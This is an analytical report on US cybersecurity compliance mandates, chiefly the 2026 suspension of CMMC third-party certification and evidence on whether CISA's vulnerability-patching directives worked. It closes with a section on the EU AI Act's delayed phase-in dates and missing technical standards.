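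| Level | Information the company holds | Controls | Who checks, and how often | Since July 13, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic contract information | 15 | The company, every year | In force |
| 2, self-assessed | CUI that is not defense-related | 110 | The company, every three years | In force, and the highest level a contract may require |
| 2, certified | Defense-related CUI | 110 | An accredited outside firm, every three years | Suspended |
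| 3 | CUI from critical programs | 134 | The department's own assessors, every three years | Suspended |

At Levels 2 and 3, a company must also affirm every year that it still complies.

A company that scored at least 88 of the 110 points received conditional Level 2 status and had 180 days to close its remaining gaps. At 88 points, it might lack as many as 22 one-point controls.

The same pass mark applies to companies that assess themselves, and it remained in force after the suspension. A company that honestly scores 85 now has an incentive to add the three points it needs to pass, and no outside assessor will check them.

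The department spread the rollout over three years to give contractors time to prepare and the assessment industry time to grow. Phase 1 began on November 10, 2025, with self-assessments, and Phase 2 was for outside certification. Phase 3 would have added Level 3 in November 2027, and Phase 4 would have extended the program to every covered contract in November 2028. Some program offices moved faster and were already asking bidders for outside certification in 2026, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, an analysis from CSIS, a Washington research institute.

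### Too few assessors

The best available official figure for demand is the Department of Defense's estimate of 10,942 Level 2 certifications a year, at about 526 hours each. *DoD Responses to Public Comment* (2024), part of the paperwork for the 2024 rule, includes a comment that quotes this estimate and questions whether the count matched the proposed rule. The estimate is at least plausible, because if all 39,204 companies that won contracts with the CUI clause in an average year needed a new certificate every three years, they would need about 13,000 assessments a year.

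The December 2025 supply figures are the department's count, as reported by GAO. The August 2026 figures come from *Reforming CMMC and Reducing Compliance Burden for the DIB* (2026), a submission to the department by The Cyber AB, the nonprofit that accredits the assessment firms. The last two rows divide the 10,942 assessments among the assessors, assuming two work on each assessment.

| | December 2025 | August 2026 |
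|---|---|---|
| Authorized assessment firms | 92 | Over 110 |
| Certified assessors | 633 | Over 1,100 |
| Assessments per firm each year | 119 | Just under 100 |
| Assessments per assessor each year | 35 | 20 |

An assessor who handled 35 companies a year would start a new assessment every week and a half, which seems implausible for work that includes reading technical records, interviewing staff and testing controls. Twenty a year, or one every two and a half weeks, might be possible if every certified assessor did the job full-time.

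The Cyber AB says that about 2,000 contractors earned Level 2 certificates between early 2025 and August 2026. That is roughly 1,250 a year, about a ninth of the department's estimate. But most contracts didn't yet require a certificate, so the low number may reflect weak demand as much as a shortage of assessors. The department suspended Phase 2 before it was clear how many assessments the industry could handle.

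Experts quoted in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) said the program needed thousands of third-party assessors instead of about 100. The figure of 100 matches the number of assessment firms. Thousands of firms would be far too many, since 2,000 would each do about five assessments a year, hardly enough to stay in business. A few thousand individual assessors is a more sensible target.

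GAO warned in March 2026 that the department had not assessed or documented how it would cope if the private sector couldn't supply enough assessments. Officials said that such factors were outside the department's control and that they hadn't known they needed to document them. They added that senior officials could waive the assessments if problems arose.

GAO criticized that plan because waivers would not produce more assessors, and frequent waivers would defeat the program's purpose of verifying that contractors comply. Under a January 2025 memo, the department also considered waivers inappropriate for work that only contractors with security clearances could do, so subcontractors on that work would have needed certificates however long they had to wait for an assessment. The department accepted GAO's recommendation to plan for outside factors. Four months later, it cited "severe shortages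 in third-party assessment capacity" as a reason for the suspension, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Years in the Making, Suspended in a Day* (2026).

The department had always controlled part of the supply of certifying firms. A firm can't certify anyone until the department's assessors have checked the firm's network against the same 110 controls. In December 2025, 14 firms were waiting for that check, and another 14 had passed it but were waiting for The Cyber AB's authorization. Authorizing all 28 would have increased the number of certifying firms by 30 percent.

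The suspension will probably make the shortage worse. Assessors invested in training and certification because the department had promised them customers, and they had already waited through three years of rulemaking. The Cyber AB says the industry can't survive another long break while the department writes new rules. It has an interest in saying so, but its reasoning is hard to dispute. If the department restarts Phase 2 in 2028, some of the 1,100 assessors will have found other work.

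### What the money pays for

The Small Business Administration (SBA) estimates that certification can cost a small firm about $593,800. The department's estimates, which mostly cover different costs, run from $4,042 to $117,768 for assessments.

| Estimate | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Department, small company | About $31,000 | The outside assessor's fee at Level 2 |
| Department, small company | About $102,000 | That fee, plus the company's own preparation, documents and staff time, and its first affirmation |
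| SBA, small firm that may assess itself | About $388,600 | Total cost of compliance |
| SBA, small firm that needs outside certification | About $593,800 | Total cost of compliance |

The department assumed that companies already had the 110 controls, as their contracts required. It therefore left out the cost of new equipment, security staff and repairs to a deficient network. CSIS considers this reasonable and notes that some critics confuse the price of an outside assessment with the larger cost of meeting the standards.

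The SBA's numbers support that criticism. A firm that assesses itself pays $388,600, or 65 percent of the higher figure. If the two groups of firms are otherwise similar, ending outside certification saves each firm that would have needed it about $205,000 but leaves most of its costs in place. The assessor's fee is about 5 percent of the SBA's total.

The $205,000 difference is twice what the department expected an outside assessment to cost, with no obvious way to reconcile the two estimates. The SBA may have counted expenses that the department left out, and the department may also have been too optimistic.

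The cost of the required security controls is hard to count as a burden of CMMC certification, though a small firm may see little difference between that cost and the cost of assessment. A machine shop that signed the clause in 2018 had promised the government those controls, and its more honest competitors had been paying for them. If the shop bought none of the required tools, it could have gone years without paying for them. An outside assessor would have made it pay for everything at once, so the owner would naturally think of the whole amount as the cost of CMMC.

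Some small firms have a much stronger complaint. CSIS reports that large contractors increasingly require Level 2 from subcontractors that don't currently need any CUI, because the contractors might want to share some with them later. A large contractor faces serious risk if it sends CUI to an unprepared supplier, and requiring Level 2 from every supplier costs it little because the suppliers pay to meet the requirement. The department had expected most small businesses to need only Level 1.

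The government adds to the problem when a program office marks harmless documents as CUI, because every company that receives them has to protect them. The department offered its acquisition staff an introductory CMMC course, aimed partly at the people who set the cybersecurity requirements in contracts. GAO reported that 267 people had completed it by September 2025. The CMMC program office wanted about 113,000 people, 70 percent of the intended audience, to take the course within a year of CMMC's start.

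### The cost of producing evidence

Proving that the controls exist is a third expense, on top of the assessor's fee and the controls themselves. The Cyber AB had to meet the 110 requirements itself, and its account of this is the most useful part of its submission, since an accreditation body has little reason to exaggerate how tedious its own program is. Assessors break the requirements into 320 objectives. The Cyber AB wrote policies that addressed individual objectives and did some exercises "solely to satisfy assessment expectations", including risk assessments that used the keywords assessors look for. It also paid for a practice assessment before the official one.

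Work like this is close to compliance theater. The Cyber AB says the wording and format it was advised to use were out of proportion to their security value. When the department asked which controls helped most, the Cyber AB named multifactor login, limits on access, logging and patching. An assessor can check much of this on the machines, so the program could probably require less writing without weakening the assessment.

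Cloud services are another large expense. For its own CUI, The Cyber AB chose Microsoft's GCC High, the service at the center of FedRAMP's long dispute with the company. The Cyber AB calls the service "extremely expensive". Contractors can choose other providers, but they must first work out whether a provider legally counts as a cloud service. If it does, they must check whether it has a valid FedRAMP listing or equivalent security, which FedRAMP's move to new rules has made harder.

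Taxpayers will cover some of these costs. In *DoD shepherds CMMC through Trump deregulatory initiative* (Federal News Network, 2025), a department official said that contractors would "pass it on to the government" and that program budgets would have to rise. But companies have to spend the money before they can recover it. Contractors with fixed-price contracts must build the cost into future bids, and a company seeking its first defense contract must pay the full cost before it earns anything from defense work. This gives an advantage to established suppliers with compliant networks, even though the department is trying to attract new ones.

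CSIS suggests ten-year government loans for the upfront costs, with repayment through contract prices or forgiveness for good performance. Connecticut, Massachusetts and Oregon already offer grants that can go toward CMMC. Loans and grants have a clear advantage over the suspension because they help small firms pay for security without making it easier for them to skip it.

### The department's case for stopping

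Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, wrote in the suspension memo that CMMC was "structurally incompatible" with the need to bring in more suppliers quickly (Ramish and Prince, 2026, *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks*). Michael Duffey, the head of acquisition, spoke of "paralyzing costs". SBA Administrator Kelly Loeffler called the program an "untenable barrier".

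The memo took effect immediately. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026), contracting officers had to remove requirements for outside and Level 3 assessments from open solicitations as soon as practicable. They had to change existing contracts before extending them or at the next routine modification. Washington Technology's *CMMC suspension caught industry off guard, but the reasons did not* (2026) reports that the timing surprised the industry, though the complaints about cost were years old.

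Davies has also criticized the program's design, saying at a conference in September that compliance "doesn't equal security" and that defenses have to keep up with the threat continuously, especially now that attackers can use frontier AI models. She added that CMMC protects data but does nothing to make a factory's production line resilient (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*).

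She is right about the limits of a check every three years. But the self-assessments that remain at Level 2 are also due every three years, so contractors still get a point-in-time check, just not an independent one. An annual affirmation doesn't solve this, because it comes from the same company. Her point about factories is a reason to add requirements for production equipment, which would raise costs for the small manufacturers she wants to help.

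Davies said that the department had received more than 1,100 responses to its questions about reform and that over half favored "putting this on hold and seeking some level of reform". That figure combines support for a pause with support for reform, but a company could want better CUI labels and still want outside certification to start on time. Even The Cyber AB supports reform. Respondents also chose whether to answer, and the questions invited complaints. The first asked for their five most prohibitive costs and burdens, and another, in the list published by the SBA Office of Advocacy, asked for changes that would "drastically reduce costs and barriers to entry". The responses help identify what bothers contractors, but they can't show how many want outside certification to end.

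Both large and small sellers supported the pause. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement backed it in *Reforming CMMC and Reducing Compliance Burden for the DIB* (2026) and argued that a shortage of assessors had driven up the cost. Its members sold the government more than $170 billion of products and services in fiscal year 2025.

On behalf of universities that do defense research, EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education, asked for more flexible requirements and better access to the department's compliance experts (Cummings, 2026, *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review*). Better access to experts would help almost everyone, but more flexible requirements are riskier because an attacker can steal the same research from a university as from a company. Research contractors also have a poor record. CSIS notes that in 2022 the department's inspector general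 reviewed ten of them and found that all ten violated NIST's standards.

### The case for outside assessors

Katie Arrington, a former chief information officer of the department, argued in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026) that this was no time to loosen the standard. Two people who have held the same job therefore disagree about the program. The research nonprofit MITRE (2024) had called independent, in-person audits "a fundamental necessity" for making sure contractors do what the clause requires. George Mason University's *CMMC Phase 2 Delay* (2026) similarly distinguishes self-assessment from independent verification.

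The Cyber AB supports this view from its own experience. It found that its self-assessments were less rigorous and thorough than the practice assessment and the official one that followed. It blamed a conflict of interest, because the IT staff who assess a network usually also run it, and their bosses may treat every gap they report as their failure. Humphrey had the same worry about software companies in 1987. The Cyber AB sells accreditation and would suffer if the department abandoned outside assessment, but here it is admitting its own weakness.

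The Cyber AB's argument about small businesses is less convincing. About 80 percent of the assessment firms are small businesses, and The Cyber AB says they have shown that small companies can meet the 110 requirements without going broke. But these firms specialize in cybersecurity, while a machine shop doesn't have experts on staff who already know what the assessor wants to see. The Cyber AB also concedes that some candidates failed. If companies that hope to check the 110 controls can't always pass, ordinary contractors' self-assessed scores deserve some suspicion.

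The Cyber AB says the department has only three options: self-assessment, government inspection and third-party certification. The department could also combine them. Suppose every contractor assessed itself and the department sent outside assessors to a random 3 percent of the 39,204 each year. That would take about 1,200 assessments, close to the pace assessors have managed. A contractor that lied would still probably not be caught in any given year, so the penalties would have to be serious. But the results would show how accurate the self-assessed scores are, which the department still doesn't know.

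### What the task force is considering

The department gave a new CMMC Reform Task Force 60 days to review the program. The group first met on July 16 and planned to publish a report. The department received more than 10,000 pages of written responses and held meetings around the country that drew over 3,000 people. Davies said humans were reading all of the responses without help from AI.

*CMMC Pause*, an October 30 blog post by the cybersecurity company Hive Systems, describes what Federal News Network learned about the results. Internal department summaries covered 997 responses, 509 of them from defense contractors. Respondents often mentioned software licenses, specialized systems, paperwork and uncertainty about what they had to protect. Some also complained about the price of outside assessments. Federal News Network used these findings in an investigation published on October 26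 to question the department's reasons for the pause. The responses suggest that much of the expense will continue without outside assessors, which fits the SBA's figures.

The task force then outlined short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). The table lists the options Hive Systems described, with their likely effects.

| Option | Likely effect |
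|---|---|
| Mark CUI more consistently | Fewer companies would have to protect harmless documents |
| Explain more clearly which systems need protection | Companies could plan with more confidence, and would have less room to exclude awkward machines |
| Give assessors more consistent guidance | Companies would need less paperwork to guard against a strict assessor |
| Recognize work done under other security frameworks | Less duplication, but some CUI controls could go unchecked where the frameworks differ |
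| Change the time for fixing certain gaps | A longer period would cost companies less and leave known weaknesses open |
| Move to the newer version of NIST's standard | More current controls, but new training and retesting |
| Restart a narrower Phase 2 | Outside checks for fewer companies, within the industry's capacity |

Better marking is probably the best place to start. It would reduce the number of companies that need Level 2 without weakening protection for anything sensitive. Contractors and defense officials both named marking as a major problem. The department can also act without waiting for contractors to change anything, because its own program offices apply the labels.

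Moving CMMC to the newer NIST standard would take longer. NIST published it in May 2024, but CMMC still uses the previous version, from 2020. The organizations that train and test assessors told GAO they could need up to a year to update their materials after the department changes its rules. A Phase 2 limited to fewer companies, such as those that hold designs for major weapons, could start sooner. But the department would have to decide which CUI matters most, and it has had trouble marking CUI consistently.

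None of these changes requires giving up outside assessment. According to Hive Systems' *Update on the CMMC Pause*, the chief information officer's staff gave five reasons for the suspension, including poorly defined CUI, outdated standards and too much focus on compliance. The department could have worked on all three while starting Phase 2 on a smaller scale.

The 60 days ended in mid-September, and Phase 2 did not begin on November 10. As of October 30 the department had approved none of the options and set no new date, and it appears to have made no decision by early December. Many contractors are preparing anyway. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that in a survey by the compliance company Redspin, most respondents said they were still working toward Level 2 certification or already had it, and most spending plans hadn't changed. Redspin's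 respondents may be more interested in certification than the average contractor.

The Cyber AB wants the department to guarantee that existing certificates will keep their value under any new system. If the roughly 2,000 certified companies each spent the $102,000 that the department estimated for a small firm, they spent about $200 million in total to prepare before the deadline. Their competitors can now bid for the same contracts using self-assessed scores.

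## Whether the mandates reduced security failures

No published study appears to show whether any of these mandates reduced break-ins. The best evidence covers only whether organizations fix known flaws on time. In November 2021 CISA ordered civilian agencies to fix a list of flaws that hackers were already exploiting. Scans suggest that agencies fix those flaws on time more often than organizations that are free to ignore the list, though agencies still miss many of the deadlines. The government's broader statistics, on maturity levels and security incidents, are too hard to interpret to show whether the other mandates reduced break-ins.

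### A mandate that outsiders can check

*BOD 22-01*, a binding operational directive from CISA to civilian agencies, created a public catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities. CISA adds a flaw if it has an official identification number, reliable evidence shows that attackers have exploited it, and a fix exists. Agencies had two weeks to fix most listed flaws, or six months if the identification number dated from before 2021. CISA gave no waivers, and an agency that couldn't fix a device in time had to take it off the network. However, agencies faced no penalty for missing a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

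The list was meant to focus agencies' effort. Attackers had publicly exploited fewer than 4 percent of known flaws, so an agency that tried to fix everything would spend most of its time on flaws that nobody was using. But attackers move quickly on the ones they do use. CISA estimated that they exploit 42 percent of those on the day of disclosure and 75 percent within 28 days, so an agency could meet every deadline and still give attackers time to get in.

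This directive is easier to evaluate than the other mandates because it deals directly with software weaknesses, which outside scans can often detect without relying on agencies' own reports. Banks, hospitals and city governments run much of the same software but aren't subject to the directive, so they can serve as a comparison group.

### What the scans found

Two sets of published figures compare agencies with other organizations.

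| Measure | Civilian agencies | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| CISA: change in the share of listed flaws left open for 45 days or more | Down 72% | Down 31% |
| Bitsight: critical flaws with a one-week deadline that were fixed on time | 53.6% | 34.2% |

The first row comes from *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000*, a CISA blog post by Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley. The comparison group was state and local governments and critical infrastructure operators that had enrolled in CISA's scanning service. The post doesn't give the starting percentages, so the difference, though it looks large, could mean only that the agencies caught up. For example, if agencies had begun with 50 percent of their flaws open that long and the others with 20 percent, both groups would have ended at about 14 percent.

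The comparison group also consisted of volunteers who knew about the catalog and had CISA scanning their systems. They probably fixed flaws faster than organizations with neither advantage, so the gap may understate the combined effect of the catalog and the order.

CISA was also evaluating its own program. Goldstein and colleagues gave the directive's deadlines as 15 and 25 days, which doesn't match the directive's text. In testimony reported by The Record, Goldstein added that agencies' exposure to listed flaws on internet-facing systems had fallen by 79 percent between fiscal years 2022 and 2023, even as the list grew, but that figure has no comparison group.

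CISA's view of agency networks was also incomplete. IANS Research's *Prep for CISA’s New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026) says that many agencies had blocked the internet addresses CISA scans from, which can make an agency look safer than it is. It isn't clear how many agencies were doing this in 2023.

The evidence in the table's second row is more independent. *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) used scans by the security company Bitsight that covered more than a million organizations. On average, agencies fixed 63 percent more of the listed flaws on time than everyone else did, an absolute gap of about 15 percentage points. Agencies still missed nearly half of the one-week deadlines for critical flaws.

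Bitsight could detect only about a fifth of the flaws on the list, mostly on internet-facing devices. Edwards found that organizations with more employees fix flaws faster, and many federal agencies are much larger than the typical organization in the sample, so some of the 15 points may be due to size rather than the directive. The comparison also can't show whether agencies were already faster before November 2021, because the deadlines didn't exist then.

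He also found that organizations of all kinds took a median of about 175 days to fix a listed flaw and 621 days to fix an unlisted one. This gap is not good evidence that the list sped up fixes, because nearly 60 percent of the listed flaws in his sample were critical, compared with 30 percent of the others. Among flaws of medium severity, there was almost no difference in speed. Organizations also have good reason to hurry when attackers are using a flaw, whether or not CISA has listed it.

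The directive probably made agencies fix listed flaws faster. CISA and Bitsight both found agencies ahead, even though they used different measures and comparison groups. The size of the effect and the number of break-ins prevented are much less certain. At least one missed deadline led to a break-in. The Register reported that hackers entered an unnamed agency through a listed flaw in Adobe's ColdFusion software that the agency should have fixed more than three months earlier.

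### Newer directives

On June 10, 2026, CISA replaced the 2021 directive and an older one on internet-facing systems with BOD 26-04 (Smith, 2026, *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*). The deadline for fixing a flaw now depends on whether the device faces the internet, whether attackers are using the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and whether the attack gives them control of the system. If all four are true, the agency has three days to fix the flaw and must check whether someone has already broken in. Agencies must start meeting the new deadlines by December 7, 2026.

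CISA made the change partly because AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. At one large agency that CISA studied, 1 percent of flaws would have had the three-day deadline and 60 percent could have waited for the next system upgrade. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalog, expects three-day deadlines to come up often and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them.

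Other organizations have been getting slower at fixing listed flaws. CyberScoop quotes Verizon figures showing that organizations fully fixed 26 percent of them in 2025, down from 38 percent the year before. If agencies held steady over the same period, that would be further evidence for the directive, but CISA doesn't seem to have published an equivalent figure for them.

To improve the measurements, the new order also requires agencies to keep their systems open to CISA's scans and confirm every quarter which of their internet addresses and domain names are exposed (CISA (2026)). If they comply, CISA will probably find devices it had been missing, and the recorded number of open flaws could rise at first even if agencies are patching faster.

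Another CISA directive had much worse results. In December 2024 the agency gave civilian agencies until June 2025 to adopt a set of secure settings for cloud software. *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders* (Starks, 2026) reports that 88 of 102 agencies missed the deadline and that 78 still hadn't complied in February 2026. The inspector general for Homeland Security blamed CISA's lack of power to enforce its directives.

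That can't be the whole explanation, because CISA couldn't punish agencies for missing its patching deadlines either. As with the logging tiers, some of the contrast comes from all-or-nothing scoring. An agency failed the cloud directive if it missed a single mandatory setting.

### Maturity ratings and incident counts

For the rest of the government's cybersecurity work, the main statistics are the annual ratings and incident reports that agencies produce under FISMA. This table uses OMB figures to show how they changed between fiscal years 2022 and 2023, when agencies were working toward the zero trust and logging deadlines.

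| Measure | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Large agencies scoring above 90 out of 100 on OMB's metrics | 1 | 12 |
| Large agencies with an "effective" security program, according to inspectors general | 8 | 8 |
| Security incidents that agencies reported | 29,319 | 32,211 |
| Incidents with an unknown or uncategorized cause | 11,144 | 5,687 |
| Phishing and other email attacks | 3,011 | 6,198 |

A reader could use the first row to argue that the mandates were working, the second to argue that nothing had changed, and the third to argue that security was getting worse.

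The first two rows differ partly because the first relies mostly on agencies' own data and the second on inspectors general. The "effective" rating is also yes-or-no, so it can miss progress. Across the government, agencies improved on 18 of the 20 core metrics that inspectors general assessed in 2023, but the number of effective programs didn't change.

Over a longer period, ratings at large agencies improved a little. Inspectors general rated five of them effective in 2019, seven in 2020, five in 2021, and eight in both 2022 and 2023. But the rating method changed in 2023. Agencies and inspectors general also told GAO that certain metrics don't always evaluate security programs accurately, FEDweek reported.

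More recent ratings of individual agencies vary widely. For fiscal year 2025, the Environmental Protection Agency reached Level 4 on 19 of 25 metrics, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the EPA’s Compliance with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2026). The Small Business Administration had reached the top logging tier in 2023, but its ratings for fiscal year 2025 were mostly low, according to FedScoop.

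The incident count is even harder to use, because it rises when agencies get better at detecting break-ins. Suppose hackers break into government systems 100 times in one year and agencies notice 40. The next year, better defenses cut break-ins to 70, but better logs let agencies notice 56. Reported incidents would rise by 40 percent even though break-ins fell by 30 percent. Agencies cited better detection as one reason for the increase in 2023, along with more automation and training and changes in how they tracked incidents.

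Changes in how agencies classify incidents can also create trends. Phishing incidents roughly doubled in 2023, while incidents with an unknown cause fell by nearly half. Attackers may have sent more phishing emails, but agencies may also have got better at recognizing phishing in cases they once would have labeled "unknown".

Even the incident totals can change after publication. GAO reported 30,659 incidents for fiscal year 2022, which OMB later corrected to 29,319. Incidents in 2023 were 9.9 percent higher than the corrected figure but only 5.1 percent higher than the earlier one.

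Many of these incidents also have little to do with the mandates. In 2023, 48 percent involved staff breaking rules about computer use or equipment being lost or stolen. A zero trust design may limit the damage from a missing laptop, but it won't prevent the loss or theft. About 99 percent of the incidents were rated "negligible" or "minor" on the government's priority scale or had too little information for a rating, and only 31 reached "medium". OMB warned that these figures can't show whether the overall risk went up or down.

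CISA's visits to agencies' most important systems are a better source because its assessors examine the systems themselves. In fiscal year 2023 they made 37 visits and found 349 problems, an average of 9.4 per visit, about the same as the year before. Poor patching was the most common problem, as it had been every year since 2021. Agencies may have fixed the listed flaws first and left others open, which would explain why patching remained a problem despite the progress CISA reported on them. The steady average doesn't prove that the mandates failed, because CISA assessed different systems each year and a count of problems doesn't show how serious they were.

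### Studies of other compliance schemes

Research on other schemes has looked more directly at whether compliance makes an organization secure. *Compliance Cautions* (Stevens et al., 2020) examined three US standards, for federal tax data, payment cards and the electric grid. It found 148 security problems, of varying severity, that could remain at an organization that followed a standard perfectly. Experts from organizations that used the standards assessed 49 of the problems and confirmed that 36 existed in their own environments. The theft of Microsoft's signing key exposed a similar gap in the federal requirements for cloud services.

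The assessment can fail even when the standard is sound. For *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (2019), Rahaman, Wang and Yao built a shopping website with 35 vulnerabilities and used it to test six scanners that check whether merchants comply with the payment-card standard. None of the scanners fully followed the industry's scanning guidelines, and merchants could get certificates with major vulnerabilities still in place. The researchers also scanned 1,203 real shopping sites and found that 86 percent had at least one violation that should have disqualified them.

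Neither study counted breaches, so neither can show that certified organizations are no safer than others. A standard with 148 problems could still prevent many attacks.

Woods and Seymour (2023) came closer to answering that question in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, a review of studies on whether particular controls reduce harm. Limiting and managing what an organization exposes to the internet was the most effective measure, followed by fast patching. Multifactor login protected individual accounts, but organizations lost much of the benefit when they applied it inconsistently. The review concluded that how well an organization implements a control matters more than whether it can say it has one.

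This evidence strengthens the case for CISA's patching directive because it links faster patching to fewer actual losses. It is less encouraging for mandates that give full credit for having a control on paper.

Britain has a simpler certification scheme, Cyber Essentials, which covers five basic areas: firewalls, secure settings, software updates, access control and protection from malware. The British government's 2024 evaluation relied heavily on surveys and interviews, which can show what companies think of the scheme but are a poor way to count attacks. The government also says that organizations with the controls make 92 percent fewer insurance claims. It is hard to tell how much of that difference the scheme caused, because companies that choose to get certified may have been safer to begin with.

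### How certification can look effective without working

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 companies, half are careful about security and half are careless. Each year hackers breach 4 percent of the careful companies and 12 percent of the careless ones. A certificate doesn't change a company's risk, but 80 percent of the careful companies get one and only 20 percent of the careless ones do.

| | Certified | Not certified |
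|---|---|---|
| Careful companies | 400, with 16 breaches | 100, with 4 breaches |
| Careless companies | 100, with 12 breaches | 400, with 48 breaches |
| All companies | 500, with 28 breaches (5.6%) | 500, with 52 breaches (10.4%) |

The certified companies suffer 46 percent fewer breaches because of selection bias, even though the certificate does nothing. Comparing careful companies only with each other would remove the bias, since their breach rate is 4 percent with or without a certificate. But an insurer or a government can't observe carefulness directly. It can adjust for company size, security spending and similar factors, which helps only to the extent that they correlate with carefulness.

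Selection would have to be much stronger than in this example to produce a 92 percent gap by itself, so the British controls may well account for some of the gap. The example shows only that the raw difference isn't enough to work out how much.

The bias can also make the rules look less effective than they are. Defense contractors with controlled unclassified information (CUI) face stricter rules than other companies partly because foreign governments want that information. If hackers attack these contractors more often, they could suffer more breaches than unregulated companies even if the rules stop most attacks.

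### What a sound study would need

The best way to remove selection bias is to choose by lottery which organizations must comply first. Phased mandates suit this because organizations join in stages anyway, and those still waiting can serve as the comparison group. The study would have to count every organization in the first group, including those that missed the deadline, because dropping them would bring back the bias by comparing careful organizations with everyone else.

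Evaluators also have to measure both groups the same way before and after the mandate. Breach reports are a poor measure because better-defended organizations may notice and report more breaches. Outside scans and simulated attacks avoid this problem because their results don't depend on what the organization notices.

Breaches are also too rare for a study of federal agencies to detect a mandate's effect on them. Suppose 10 percent of organizations have a serious breach each year and a mandate reduces that to 7 percent, which would be a very good result. By a standard calculation, a one-year study would need about 1,350 organizations in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, and there are only about 100 civilian agencies. Researchers would have to study something more common, such as security flaws, and measure how long agencies take to fix them.

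It is too late to measure well how most of the mandates affected security failures. OMB gave all civilian agencies the same zero trust deadline, which left no comparison group, and it withdrew the software attestation form without testing it. Before its 2027 deadline, the Defense Department could still compare systems that have reached its zero trust target with similar ones that haven't by running the same simulated attacks on both.

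CISA's new patching directive could supply good data almost immediately. For flaws that now have a three-day deadline, researchers could compare how quickly agencies and other large organizations fix them before and after December 7, 2026. FedRAMP requires cloud providers to adopt matching rules by the same date (FedRAMP, 2026), so the study could include those providers. CISA's monitoring would cover devices that outside scans can't reach, though it has gaps in the cloud. Homeland Security told GAO that it had completed only an initial design for one of its cloud monitoring capabilities and was still choosing the first agencies to use it.

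CMMC is the only one of these mandates that covers enough organizations for a study of breaches. The Defense Department has already missed one chance to collect data for such a study. It planned to test the first version of CMMC on up to 15 contracts in fiscal year 2021 but didn't include the requirement in any of them, and GAO found that the department hadn't decided when or how to analyze the results. Roughly 2,000 companies now have Level 2 certificates, but they are of limited use for a study because most of them got certified before they had to.

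If the department restarts outside certification, it won't have enough assessors for everyone in the first year. It could choose 1,500 companies by lottery to be assessed first and 1,500 similar ones to wait a year, then hire testers to scan and attack a sample from each group. The second group would still have to meet the same 110 requirements and report their own scores, so the study would measure the added effect of outside assessment.

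## AI rules phased in by date

Some governments now phase in AI rules by date, as OMB did with zero trust and event logging, and have run into similar problems. The European Union postponed its main rules for high-risk AI by at least a year because the technical standards and the authorities needed to apply them weren't ready. US agencies had until April 3, 2026, to put safeguards on their riskiest uses of AI or stop using them, and some met the deadline partly by deciding that a use was less risky than they had previously judged. California and New York chose lighter rules, which mostly require the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and neither state requires an outside check.

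### The EU AI Act's dates

The EU AI Act, which entered into force on August 1, 2024, bans a few uses of AI and puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include stand-alone systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and safety components of products the EU already regulates, such as medical devices. Companies that sell high-risk systems must, among other things, manage the risks, keep logs and design the systems so that a person can oversee them.

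EU lawmakers originally spread the Act's duties over three years. They changed the schedule in July 2026 with the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The table combines the regulation's dates with those in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service updates.

| Rule | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
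|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses; AI training for staff | February 2, 2025 | Unchanged, but with a weaker training duty |
| Duties for makers of general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Marking of AI-generated content | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026, for systems already on sale |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
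| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | None | December 2, 2026 |

The EU weakened the training duty after it had applied for almost 18 months. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now they only have to take measures to support that knowledge.

### The missing standards

The Act's requirements for high-risk systems are broad. For example, a system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the Act sets no number. Technical standards are supposed to turn such phrases into specific tests and records. If a company follows an officially recognized standard, authorities presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. A company can comply without a standard, but it has to work out for itself what "appropriate" means and be ready to defend that interpretation.

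In May 2023 the European Commission, the EU's executive, asked two standards bodies to write the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, 14 months after the second deadline and 14 months before the first high-risk rules apply. The rest were still in development.

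Some EU countries were also late in setting up the bodies that would supervise companies or approve outside assessors. The Defense Department gave a similar reason for suspending CMMC's outside assessments, but the EU at least set a new date.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed linking the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards or other support. The rules would have started soon after the Commission declared the support ready, and no later than December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those built into products. Parliament and the member states dropped the link and made those two dates the fixed start dates. Companies now know when the rules will start, but the rules can no longer start sooner if the standards are ready early.

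A good argument against linking the rules' start date to the standards was that industry experts help write the standards, so companies that wanted more time would have had some influence over when the rules began. But a fixed date can arrive before the standards are finished, as the first one did.

### Whether the delay was justified

If the high-risk rules had applied in August 2026, a small company selling exam-grading software to schools would have had to guess what regulators wanted, pay for advice, and perhaps redo the work once the standards appeared. In some countries, there would have been no authority to answer its questions or pursue a competitor that ignored the law. EU lawmakers concluded that these problems outweighed the benefits of keeping the original date.

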